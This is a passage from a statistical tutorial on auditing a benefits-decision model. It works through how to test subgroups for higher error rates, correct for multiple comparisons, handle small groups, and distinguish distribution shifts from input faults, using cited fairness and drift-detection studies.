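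The winner's curse makes that calculation too optimistic. If the true rate is 70 per cent and luck added the other 10 points, 20 appeals give only 42 per cent power. The office would need about 40 appeals, a year's worth, for 80 per cent power. A disappointing result after six months would therefore be weak evidence that the original finding was a false alarm.

Sample splitting gives an answer sooner, because the analyst divides the existing cases at random, searches one half and tests the results on the other. Siegl and colleagues did this in the experiments on census and bank data described earlier. For each subgroup their search found, they drew 1,000 random sets of cases from the half they had not searched, each matching the subgroup in size and balance of outcomes. The p-value was the share of these sets on which the model did at least as badly as on the subgroup.

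A split also makes small subgroups harder to find. Each half would contain about 20 appeals from platform workers, of which perhaps 16 succeeded. In a search of 500 subgroups with 20 appeals each, about three would do that well by luck, so platform workers might not rank first. The office could test the top five subgroups, but it would then have to test each at the 1 per cent level, which requires 16 successes out of 20. The chance of detecting a true success rate of 80 per cent would fall from 80 to 63 per cent. All the cases from a repeat applicant should go in the same half, or the test cases will not be independent of the search.

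### Why clusters cannot be counted

A search over rules has a known number of candidates, so if there are 500 possible rules, the analyst divides the significance threshold by 500. Clustering has no fixed list of candidates, because the program uses the cases to draw each group's boundaries. If it also uses the model's errors, as Domino does, it can draw the boundaries to include as many errors as possible.

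Suppose the program returns ten clusters. Dividing the significance threshold by ten would be far too lenient, because the program searched an enormous number of possible groupings to find those ten. The analyst may also have tried several embeddings and several numbers of clusters before settling on ten. Dividing by the number of possible groupings would leave a threshold that almost no cluster could meet, because 40 appeals alone can form more than a trillion subsets.

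Sample splitting avoids this problem, and Cherian and Candès recommend it when there is no limit on the collection of subgroups. For example, an analyst can use a decision tree to produce a short list of subgroups from one part of the data, then test them on the other. With clusters, the program has to assign the fresh cases to clusters without using their true outcomes. Otherwise it will again group the errors together, and the test will confirm whatever the search found.

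The analyst still has to check a cluster's description separately, on every case in the test half that fits it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that collects those cases.

### Shuffling the results and searching again

An analyst who cannot set aside half the cases can instead measure how small a p-value the search finds by chance. The analyst shuffles the outcomes of the office's 2,000 appeals among the applicants and leaves the rest of each record unchanged, so that any link between the type of applicant and the outcome is accidental. The analyst then runs the entire search, records the smallest p-value, and repeats the shuffle and search 1,000 times.

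Suppose the real search covered 1,000 subgroups and its smallest p-value was the platform workers' 0.00009. If 40 of the 1,000 shuffled searches produced a p-value at least as small, the chance of such a result when no subgroup is different is about 4 per cent. Platform workers would pass this test, although they fail the Bonferroni correction. Many of the subgroups contain nearly the same people, such as "paid weekly" and "paid weekly and renting". Bonferroni counts each as a separate chance of a false alarm, while the shuffled searches account for the overlap. Cherian and Candès take a related approach for certificates, bootstrapping the data and recording the largest deviation across all the groups each time. This also improves on Bonferroni when groups overlap.

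Shuffling also works for clustering, as long as the analyst repeats every step that used the results. Repeating a 12-minute search 1,000 times would take one computer more than eight days, though several computers could share the work. Shuffling also doesn't correct for the winner's curse. Even if the top result is probably not luck, the 80 per cent is still likely to be too high.

The analyst also has to decide what to keep fixed when shuffling. If one town's appeal panel is unusually generous, the office should shuffle results only within each town, or the search will just pick up the effect of the panel's generosity. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, shuffles group labels only among patients with the same outcome.

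### Small subgroups

The same rate is much stronger evidence in a larger subgroup. An overturn rate of 80 per cent has a p-value of 0.055 with 10 appeals, 0.006 with 20 and 0.00009 with 40. *FreaAI* (2021) gives a similar example for accuracy, in which doubling a subgroup from 14 correct answers out of 21 to 28 out of 42 lowers its p-value to about 0.04.

Some subgroups are too small to pass the Bonferroni correction even if every appeal succeeds. With 500 candidates, a subgroup with 13 appeals would fail, because the chance of all 13 succeeding is about 0.00012. If 10% of refused applicants appeal, most subgroups with fewer than about 140 refusals are too small to pass.

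One response is to set a minimum subgroup size, which also reduces the number of candidates and so helps the larger subgroups to pass. *KAISEN* marks groups below its minimum as too small to test. For the others, it reports how large a difference it could have detected, and warns that a result from too few cases is not evidence that no disparity exists. This is better than leaving small groups out of the results, because a reader might then assume the office had checked them. Lum and colleagues object that removing small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. In the census data they used, some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one.

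Shrinkage keeps the small subgroups but pulls their estimates towards a more reliable average. In its simplest form, the analyst adds some imaginary average cases to each subgroup. With 20 imaginary appeals, half of them successful, the estimate is

(successes + 10) / (appeals + 20).

The estimated overturn rate for a subgroup that won 4 appeals out of 4 falls from 100 to 58 per cent, while the rate for platform workers, who won 32 out of 40, falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Platform workers now rank above the tiny subgroup, which seems right. Using 20 imaginary cases assumes that true overturn rates vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The analyst can estimate that standard deviation from the office's own data, using the corrected variance described earlier. If the true rates hardly vary, the analyst should add more imaginary cases.

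The average that estimates are pulled towards also matters. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) pools related groups, such as people of the same age, instead of pulling every estimate towards the overall figure. Its particular focus is groups of 25 people or fewer. The office could pull its estimate for platform workers towards the figure for other people with irregular pay. Shrinkage assumes that a subgroup probably resembles related ones. That assumption is least safe for an unrepresented subgroup, which may be new because it is different. An analyst should show the original estimate next to the shrunken one.

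### Whether strict correction hides the people most harmed

Strict correction protects the office from chasing chance results, but small subgroups pay for it. They have the least data, and if the model never saw them in training they may also suffer the most errors. Suppose the office searches 1,000 subgroups with 20 appeals each. In 20 of these subgroups the true overturn rate is 80 per cent, and in the other 980 it is 50 per cent:

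| | Bonferroni correction | No correction, 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Successes needed out of 20 | 19 | 15 |
| True cases found, out of 20 | 1 or 2 | 16 |
| False alarms | Almost none | About 20 |

There are about 20 false alarms instead of 50 because appeals come in whole numbers, and requiring 15 successes out of 20 is stricter than testing at 5 per cent. The correction avoids those 20 false alarms but misses 14 or 15 more subgroups that really are different.

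Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the office does after a flag. If it would rewrite its model or announce that it had discriminated against someone, 20 false alarms would be intolerable. If it would only re-review 30 files from each flagged subgroup, the lenient search would require re-reviewing about 1,080 files and would find most of the problems. The chance variation that produced a false flag does not affect the re-review results. The office can then apply a strict correction to those results, which has to account for only 36 candidates instead of 1,000.

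This reply seems persuasive, provided that nobody reports the flags as findings in the meantime. Waiting six months for 20 fresh appeals would mean about 70 more wrong refusals, since the re-review estimate is that the office wrongly refuses about 140 platform workers a year. A lenient standard is harder to defend if each re-review is expensive or if staff begin to ignore flags because so many turn out to be false alarms. An office that can do only a few re-reviews could start with the subgroups in which a wrong refusal does the most harm.

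### When equally accurate models disagree

The corrections so far deal with chance in who appealed or which cases the analyst drew, but chance also affects the model itself. A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the program reads the cases. With a different seed, the same program and data can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but treats some people differently.

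In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times to predict incomes from US census data. Overall performance barely changed, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely. When the researchers fixed the order of the data and changed only the network's starting values, most of that variation disappeared. The gap also changed between passes through the data within a single training run. They traced the changes in the gap to under-represented groups, for whom the model's predictions were least stable.

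A group that is missing from training may be at even greater risk. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared ten models that detect eye disease in photographs and differ only in their random seed. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

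The same paper looked at ten models for diagnosing skin conditions, whose accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. To see whether small sample sizes could explain this, it shuffled the skin-type labels among the images. Chance could explain the variation in three of the four types tested. The fourth, with 798 images, showed more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). That result would not pass the Bonferroni limit for four tests, which is 0.0125, and the paper calls the analysis exploratory.

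Individual decisions can also depend on the seed. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 models on medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in some of their starting values. In the main experiments, statistical tests found no difference in accuracy between models in the same set, except for two models in one set. Yet the models in a set disagreed on anywhere from 1.2 per cent of cases, for one set of blood-cell models, to 50 per cent, for one set of breast-ultrasound models. There were also cases that every model in a set got wrong, and comparing models cannot reveal those errors because the models all agree.

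If version 1.0 wrongly refused 140 platform workers, those people lost their benefits, and the problem is real even if another seed would have produced fewer wrong refusals. Noise from the seed matters when the benefits office asks why the refusals happened or whether it has fixed the problem. Suppose a retrained model wrongly refuses 28 per cent fewer platform workers than version 1.0. The improvement might come from the new training data or from a luckier seed. To check, the office could train each version ten times with different seeds and see whether the two sets of results overlap. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes the same point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

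### A study of intensive care across hospitals

A preprint from September 2026 shows that many of these problems can arise in one audit. Adu Bonsu, in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looked for groups of intensive-care patients on whom two models performed differently. The models used 15 facts, such as age, blood pressure and diagnosis, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

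Both models were trained on 39,046 admissions from the MIMIC-IV database. The main test used 50,650 other admissions, some from MIMIC-IV and most from eICU-CRD, which covers 208 hospitals. Adu Bonsu fixed a list of 158 subgroups in advance, including subgroups defined by one characteristic and by combinations of two or three. He used AUC to measure how well each model ranked patients who died above those who survived.

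The random forest had an overall AUC of 0.802 and the logistic regression 0.753. The difference of 0.049 exceeded the study's preset limit of 0.02 for comparable models. Adu Bonsu kept that limit and acknowledged that the comparison shows only how two particular models differ. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about equally good models, since the forest might do better on a subgroup simply because it is the better model overall.

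In nine of the 158 subgroups, the difference in AUC was clearly larger than 0.05, the smallest gap the study counted. Eight of the nine consisted of heart patients. When Adu Bonsu added three more models and looked for a gap between any two of the five, the number rose to 67, so the choice of models strongly affected which subgroups looked vulnerable.

He also combined the AUC gap and the death rate into an index of vulnerability. No subgroup met the full rule for high priority, before or after correction for multiple testing. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, at 0.307 against a threshold of 0.25, but there were only 581 of them and the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397. Heart patients as a whole, with 3,386 patients, were the only one of the nine subgroups large enough for adequate statistical power.

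Power was poor for most combinations:

| Type of subgroup | Share with adequate power |
|---|---|
| One characteristic | 75% |
| Two characteristics | 31% |
| Three characteristics | 0% |
| All | 37% |

A finding of no high-priority subgroups is therefore weak reassurance, and Adu Bonsu warns against reading it as evidence that the models agree.

The rankings were also unstable. He ranked the subgroups by the index in the test data and by the AUC gap in a separate set of data. The rank correlation was 0.032, which is almost no relationship. Part of the reason may be that the index includes the death rate and the gap does not. Even so, it would be unwise to re-review subgroups strictly in the order of a single ranking.

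In the study's simulations, with groups of 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the method still detected a difference 61 per cent of the time, about twice as often as its formula predicted. The formula became more reliable at around 200 patients. In the test data, the index ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across the 145 hospitals with at least 50 patients. Adu Bonsu takes this range as a reason for each hospital to run its own audit. But with as few as 50 patients at some hospitals, the highest and lowest of 145 results would be far apart even if the models behaved the same way everywhere.

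## How to tell a real shift from other causes

In the re-review, an estimated 35 per cent of the benefits office's refusals of platform workers were wrong, compared with about 14 per cent of its other refusals. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the office still needs to find the cause. A change in the applicants, a faulty income formula and a new threshold can all produce extra errors, and each needs a different fix.

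A covariate shift is a change in which kinds of case arrive, such as a rise in the number of applicants with irregular pay. An outcome shift is a change in how the outcome depends on the recorded features, such as the one that follows when the office starts to count cleaners' yearly bonuses as income. These and the other main causes leave different traces in the decision log:

| Cause | What the log would show | Remedy |
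|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of cases changes, but the error rate for each kind of case does not | Retrain with more weight on the kinds that have become common, or collect the kinds that are missing |
| Outcome shift | People with the same inputs have different outcomes from before | Collect new outcomes and retrain, or add a missing fact |
| Changed definition of an input | One field's values jump on a certain date or with a new software version | Correct the field and rescore the affected cases |
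| Lasting weakness | The error rate has been high since the model went into use | Add better features or more examples |
| New threshold | Refusals jump on one date while scores stay the same | Reconsider the threshold |
| Change in staffing | Recommendations stay the same, but overrides change | Train or supervise staff |
| New appeal rules | Appeals change, but the error rate in re-reviews does not | None for the model |

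### Ruling out the office's own decisions

The office can start with the changes it made itself, because it knows their dates. Suppose it refuses 20 per cent of cleaners in September and 26 per cent in October, when it raises the approval threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. An analyst can apply the old threshold to the October scores. If the refusal rate falls back to 20 per cent, the new threshold explains the whole rise. A higher threshold tends to cause more wrong refusals and fewer wrong approvals, even if the scores are no less accurate.

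A change in staffing affects the final decisions but not the recommendations. The model wrongly recommended refusing an estimated 190 platform workers, and staff caught 50 of these errors, leaving 140 wrong refusals. If experienced caseworkers left and their replacements caught only 20, there would be 170 wrong refusals with the same model and the same applicants. An analyst should therefore calculate error rates for the recommendations as well as the final decisions.

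New appeal rules can change the overturn rate even if the office decides cases the same way as before. If the office halves the time limit for appeals, fewer people will probably appeal, and the overturn rate could rise or fall. The error rate in a random re-review of refusals would stay the same.

A lasting weakness is present from the day the model goes into use. Suppose the office re-reviews some of each quarter's refusals of platform workers and finds that about 35 per cent were wrong every time. Nothing has changed for these applicants. But if their share of applications grows from 1 to 3 per cent over the year, the office's overall error rate will rise. That growth is a covariate shift for the office as a whole, so an analyst should establish whose error rate has changed before looking for the cause.

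### Splitting a rise in errors into two parts

Cleaners are a better example than platform workers here, because the training data included them. Suppose the office establishes the right answer for a random sample of cleaners from before the model went into use and for another from last year. It then runs the same model with the same threshold on both samples:

| | Earlier share | Earlier error rate | Recent share | Recent error rate |
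|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners with one employer | 80% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Cleaners with several employers | 20% | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| All cleaners | 100% | 8% | 100% | 18% |

The overall error rate is the sum (Σ) of each kind's share multiplied by its error rate. The rise of 10 percentage points is therefore

Σ (recent share × recent error rate) − Σ (earlier share × earlier error rate).

To split it, the analyst adds and subtracts Σ (recent share × earlier error rate). This is the error rate recent cleaners would have if the model were still as accurate for each kind as before. Rearranging gives

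covariate part = Σ (recent share − earlier share) × earlier error rate

outcome part = Σ recent share × (recent error rate − earlier error rate).

With the recent shares and the earlier error rates, the model would be wrong about 12.5 per cent of cleaners. The covariate part is therefore 12.5 − 8 = 4.5 points, and the outcome part is 18 − 12.5 = 5.5 points.

The second part is evidence of an outcome shift because the model always gives the same answer to the same inputs. If the kinds of case are narrow enough, the model's error rate for one kind can change only if the outcomes change. With dozens of features, a table like this would be too large to be practical, so analysts train statistical models to estimate the error rate for each case.

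Retraining on the old cases, with more weight on cleaners who have several employers, might reduce the covariate part. It would do little for the outcome part, because the old cases contain nothing about the bonus rule.

The split depends slightly on the order of calculation. If the analyst changes the error rates first and the shares second, the covariate part is 4.8 points and the outcome part is 5.2.

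Selective labels can also look like an outcome shift, as Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. Suppose a lender starts requiring a guarantor for applicants with low savings but does not record who has one. Approved borrowers with low savings will then repay more often than before, even though the applicants have not changed.

### When an input changes its meaning

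A broken data feed can look like a change in the population. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. If customers listen less, their recorded listening falls and they are more likely to leave. Recorded listening also falls if the software cannot find some customers' records and enters zeros, much as the software in Allegheny County did with family records. Those customers are no more likely to leave than before.

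The researchers tried two existing ways of estimating the model's performance without new outcomes. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that the recorded values have changed but the people have not, so it pairs new cases with old ones and borrows their outcomes. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many leavers the model finds with how many of its warnings are right:

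| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software entered zeros for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did better than assuming no change only when its own assumption was right. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better.

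An analyst can often tell whether a shift is real if the log keeps the source of each input. If the same payments gave one monthly income in June and another in July, the formula changed. In the courier's case, the office used the same formula all along, but that formula misleads only when pay varies. An analyst who had only the monthly figures would find that some people on €2,643 a month qualified after all, and could mistake this for an outcome shift.

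### How SHIFT works

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that looks for a subgroup in which a model's performance drops sharply, and then for the cause. SHIFT compares a source, such as the hospital where developers trained the model, with a target, such as another hospital that now uses it. The source and target can also be two periods at the same organisation.

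In the first stage, SHIFT tests whether covariate shift has reduced accuracy too much in any subgroup, and separately whether outcome shift has. It applies the split described above within each subgroup. To avoid alarms about trivial changes, the analyst decides in advance the largest loss to tolerate and the smallest subgroup to consider, for example 5 percentage points and 5 per cent of cases.

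If the first stage finds a problem, the second looks for a few features that could explain it. SHIFT calculates how much accuracy each subgroup would have lost if only those features had shifted. It rejects the explanation if any subgroup's actual loss clearly exceeds that amount by more than the tolerance. A person then checks the explanations it can't reject. A small data set can produce a long list of possible causes because the test has too little evidence to reject many of them.

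SHIFT finds a candidate subgroup in one part of the data and tests it on the rest. To look for an outcome shift, it trains models on the first part to estimate each case's chance of error in the source and in the target. The candidate subgroup contains the cases whose estimated chance of error is higher in the target by more than the tolerance. Because SHIFT tests only this subgroup, and on separate data, it doesn't need to correct for the other subgroups it might have chosen. Another program summarises the subgroup as a set of readable rules.

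Singh and colleagues measured SHIFT's power in simulations where a shift affected only a small subgroup. SHIFT had a power of 0.56 (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.70) for detecting an outcome shift and 0.94 (0.84 to 0.98) for a covariate shift. The better of two standard tests had a power of 0.26 for the outcome shift and 0.46 for the covariate shift. The sample size for these runs is given as 2,000 cases from each setting in the paper's appendix, but as 8,000 in the main text.

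SHIFT missed the outcome shift nearly half the time. The test was hard because the affected subgroup made up only 7.8 per cent of cases and overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Detecting that some subgroup is affected is also easier than identifying which one. In the covariate simulation, where SHIFT nearly always raised an alarm, it identified the members of the true subgroup with only 41.9 per cent accuracy.

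### Hospital readmissions and health insurance

The first case study concerns a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Developers trained it at an academic hospital, and the researchers tested it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. They had 7,468 cases from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital. Average accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower at the safety-net hospital. When they used SHIFT to test for covariate shift, they found a subgroup with 41.8 per cent of that hospital's patients in which accuracy was 15.4 points lower.

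A patient's number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both the covariate shift and the outcome shift. Singh and colleagues suspected that the field meant different things at the two hospitals. Counting visits differently changes how often each number appears, which looks like a covariate shift, and how many patients with a given number return to hospital, which looks like an outcome shift. They checked and found that the hospitals had extracted the field differently.

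After an input fault was corrected, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup. The paper does not report whether the outcome shift also disappeared. Even so, SHIFT had pointed to the fault, which retraining might have hidden.

The second case study used census data to predict who has public health insurance. The researchers applied a model from Nebraska, where 19.9 per cent of people in the data had such insurance, to Louisiana, where 40.4 per cent did. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up 50.6 per cent of the Louisiana cases. Demographic features could explain the losses from both kinds of shift.

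The researchers then tried three ways to update the model with 2,000 cases from Louisiana. One retrained it for everyone on all the features. Another used only the employment features, which a rival method had picked out. The targeted update used the demographic features and changed the predictions only for the subgroup that SHIFT had found. These are the AUCs, multiplied by 100, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

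| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original model lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) |
| Full retraining | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) |
| Employment features only | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) |

The targeted update had the highest AUC, 1.8 points above full retraining, but their intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. In the affected subgroup, the two were almost equal.

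More of the evidence for the targeted update comes from people outside the group it targeted. In another subgroup, full retraining had an AUC of only 41.8 (24.6–59.2), compared with 66.4 (46.8–83.6) for the targeted update. These intervals are very wide and overlap. The researchers also chose this subgroup because full retraining did badly there, which biases the comparison towards the targeted update. The result is still a good reason to check everyone else's results after retraining a model to help one group.

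### When a group has no earlier accuracy

SHIFT needs outcomes from both the source and the target, and it considers only subgroups that reach the minimum size in both. The office's training data included no platform workers, so SHIFT would have no earlier accuracy to compare with. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) presents a similar, earlier method with the same limitation and leaves that limitation to future work.

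The small number of platform workers is another obstacle. They make up 1 per cent of the log, while both case studies used a minimum subgroup size of 5 per cent, and the subgroups SHIFT reported contained roughly half of all cases. Singh and colleagues recommend setting the minimum at 100 cases or more. The office has outcomes for 140 of its refusals of platform workers, counting appeals and re-reviews, and would have to split these between finding a subgroup and testing it.

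Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) offer a partial solution in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They calculate the outcome part only on kinds of case that are common in both data sets, and put the errors on rare or unseen kinds in a third part. If p is how common a kind of case is in the training data and q is how common it is in the log, its weight in the shared cases is proportional to

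p × q / (p + q).

For platform workers p is zero, so they get no weight and all their errors count toward the third part. This part compares the error rate on all recent cases with the error rate on the shared cases, and it can be calculated without knowing the model's earlier accuracy for the new group.

At the office, about 14.4 per cent of all refusals were wrong, compared with 13.9 per cent when platform workers are excluded. If the other applicants resemble those in the training data, the third part is only about 0.4 points. It is small because platform workers account for only 2 per cent of the refusals, but the gap for them is 21 points. An analyst should therefore look at the gap for the group as well as its effect on the average.

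The office can also split that 21-point gap into covariate shift and outcome shift, terms that *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) applies to differences between subgroups rather than changes over time. Suppose the office reweights its re-reviewed refusals of other applicants to match the platform workers' recorded incomes, household sizes and rents, and the error rate rises from 14 to 18 per cent. Then 4 of the 21 points come from platform workers having harder inputs. The other 17 arise because the same inputs go with different outcomes for platform workers, which points to a missing or misleading input. The office would need to re-review more than 100 files of other applicants for a reliable answer.

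Another baseline is the number of qualified applicants that the model's scores predict. Suppose the 400 refused platform workers have an average score of 0.18. The scores then predict that 72 of them qualify, while the re-review estimate is 140. If the 19,600 other refused applicants have an average score of 0.14, the scores predict about 2,744, which is close to the re-review estimate of 2,732. The scores are therefore much too low for platform workers but about right for other applicants.

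### Tracking subgroups over time

Once a group is in the log, the office can track its error rate. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) presents a program for this called DriftInspector. It lists every combination of features that covers at least a chosen share of the training data, then compares the model's accuracy on each combination between a reference period and a recent one. It raises an alarm if the difference is more than five times its standard error.

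Suppose the office knows the right answer for 500 cleaners from each of two quarters, and the error rate rises from 8 to 18 per cent. The difference is 4.7 times its standard error, which is too small to set off the alarm. With 600 cleaners from each quarter, it would be 5.2 times, which is large enough. A strict limit is reasonable for a program that may track nearly 200,000 overlapping subgroups, as this one did on census data. But cleaners submit only about 500 applications a quarter, and the office does not usually learn the right answer for all of them.

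In experiments on census data, Giobergia and colleagues created drift by reversing the outcomes of some people in one subgroup. DriftInspector correctly detected whether there was drift in 92 per cent of experiments, compared with 87 per cent for the best method that tracked only overall accuracy. On photographs of faces, which they blurred instead, the figures were 99 and 91 per cent. DriftInspector's advantage came mainly from small subgroups. When drift affected 10 per cent of people or more, the methods that tracked overall accuracy also did very well.

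The program may not rank the right description first. In one example with faces, the subgroup that the researchers had altered ranked 17th, and many of those above it were narrower versions of it. An analyst should look for what the top results have in common.

DriftInspector chooses its subgroups from the training data, so it would not track platform workers unless someone added them by hand. The office could add them as soon as it discovers them and use their first few months as the reference period. This would show whether the model was getting worse for platform workers, but not that it had been wrong about them from the start.

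### Estimating errors without new outcomes

Tracking accuracy requires outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Some recent methods try to estimate errors without them. Leest and colleagues recreate a suspected fault in old cases that do have outcomes. Their method works as follows:

1. Use the software's own records to establish what went wrong, such as how often it failed to find a customer's file.
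2. Damage the old inputs in the same way.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only fields that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on these cases and count its errors.
5. Repeat the test with one fault repaired, to estimate how much that repair would help.

The evaluation covered twelve public data sets and three further prediction tasks. For the streaming service with missing inputs, the method's F1 estimates were off by an average of 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change gave a better F1 estimate for loan defaults with missing inputs.

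A twelve-week example shows why this could be useful. In the sixth week, the software failed to find a substantial share of customer profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. A less obvious fault in how it classified payment methods was doing more harm. In the eighth week, however, the estimate missed a sharp fall in the model's real performance when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. The researchers created all the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that someone had already identified them, so an office would probably get worse results.

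Ulichney and Coston estimate a model's errors in a new population that has no outcomes, using old data with selective labels. They give each old case with an outcome a weight:

weight = density ratio / chance that such a case has an outcome.

If a kind of borrower is twice as common in the new population, and the lender approved only one in five such applicants, each one with a repayment record counts 2 / 0.2 = 10 times. The full method adds a correction that makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in these weights. In tests on intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that accounted for only the new population or only the selective labels.

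The weight can't be used for an unrepresented subgroup. If the subgroup has no old cases, the density ratio is infinite, and if the lender refused everyone in it, the chance of observing an outcome is zero. The method also assumes no outcome shift.

Every method of this kind needs some assumption about what has stayed the same. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports error estimates 30 to 70 per cent better than earlier methods, but notes that the problem has no definite answer if the new population can differ in any way. A change like the cleaners' bonus rule does not show up in the inputs. These methods can help an analyst decide where to collect outcomes first, but they cannot replace collecting them.

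### Choosing a repair

Cai and colleagues matched repairs to causes with a model that uses US census data to predict who has a job:

| Problem | Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody over 25 in the training data | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Reweight the existing data | 69% | 80% |
| Level of education missing, and model moved from West Virginia to Maryland | Add education | 61% | 70% |

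The researchers had created these problems themselves, so they knew which repair should work. The benefits office may have two of the problems at once, because its training data contained no platform workers and the converted income hides how much their pay varies.

The quickest way to protect applicants is to send these cases to staff. The model recommends refusing about 450 platform workers a year, or nine a week, and a caseworker could check each case against the applicant's payslips. Ideally, caseworkers should decide before they see the recommendation, so that they do not simply follow it. The log should record that a rule sent these cases to staff. Otherwise, a later analyst could conclude from the extra reversals that the model had suddenly got worse.

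Collecting labels helps the office find the cause and gives it the outcomes it needs for retraining. It also changes the next log, which will contain more known errors for platform workers because the office looked for them. So the log should record whether each label came from an appeal, a random re-review or a special check, and how likely the case was to be chosen.

Correcting an input often takes less work than retraining. When the office recalculated incomes from a four-week average, 120 of the 400 refused platform workers moved below the income limit. That could account for most of the estimated 140 wrong refusals. The office should still test the correction on cases with known outcomes before adopting it, because a model can come to depend on a faulty input. In the streaming example, Leest and colleagues found that replacing out-of-date listening figures with current ones slightly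 lowered the F1 score in the twelfth week.

In the next log, the recorded incomes of people with irregular weekly pay will change on the day the formula is corrected. A classifier that compares old and new cases could then flag these people as a new kind of applicant. To prevent this, the log needs to include the formula version used for each case. The overturn rate will probably fall too, because appeals about the conversion will stop.

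The office should normally correct the input before retraining the model. If it retrains first, the model may learn to discount high incomes for people paid through an app. When someone later fixes the formula, the model would then discount accurate incomes and approve people who do not qualify. The new training data should also include platform workers whom the office refused, with outcomes from the re-review, because they may differ from those it approved.

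A new version changes what the scores mean, so a 0.31 from version 2.0 is not comparable with the courier's 0.31 from version 1.0. The office can run both versions on the same applications for a few months, use only the new one for decisions, and log both scores. Version 2.0 will also approve some platform workers whom version 1.0 would have refused, and their tax records the following spring will show how many qualified.
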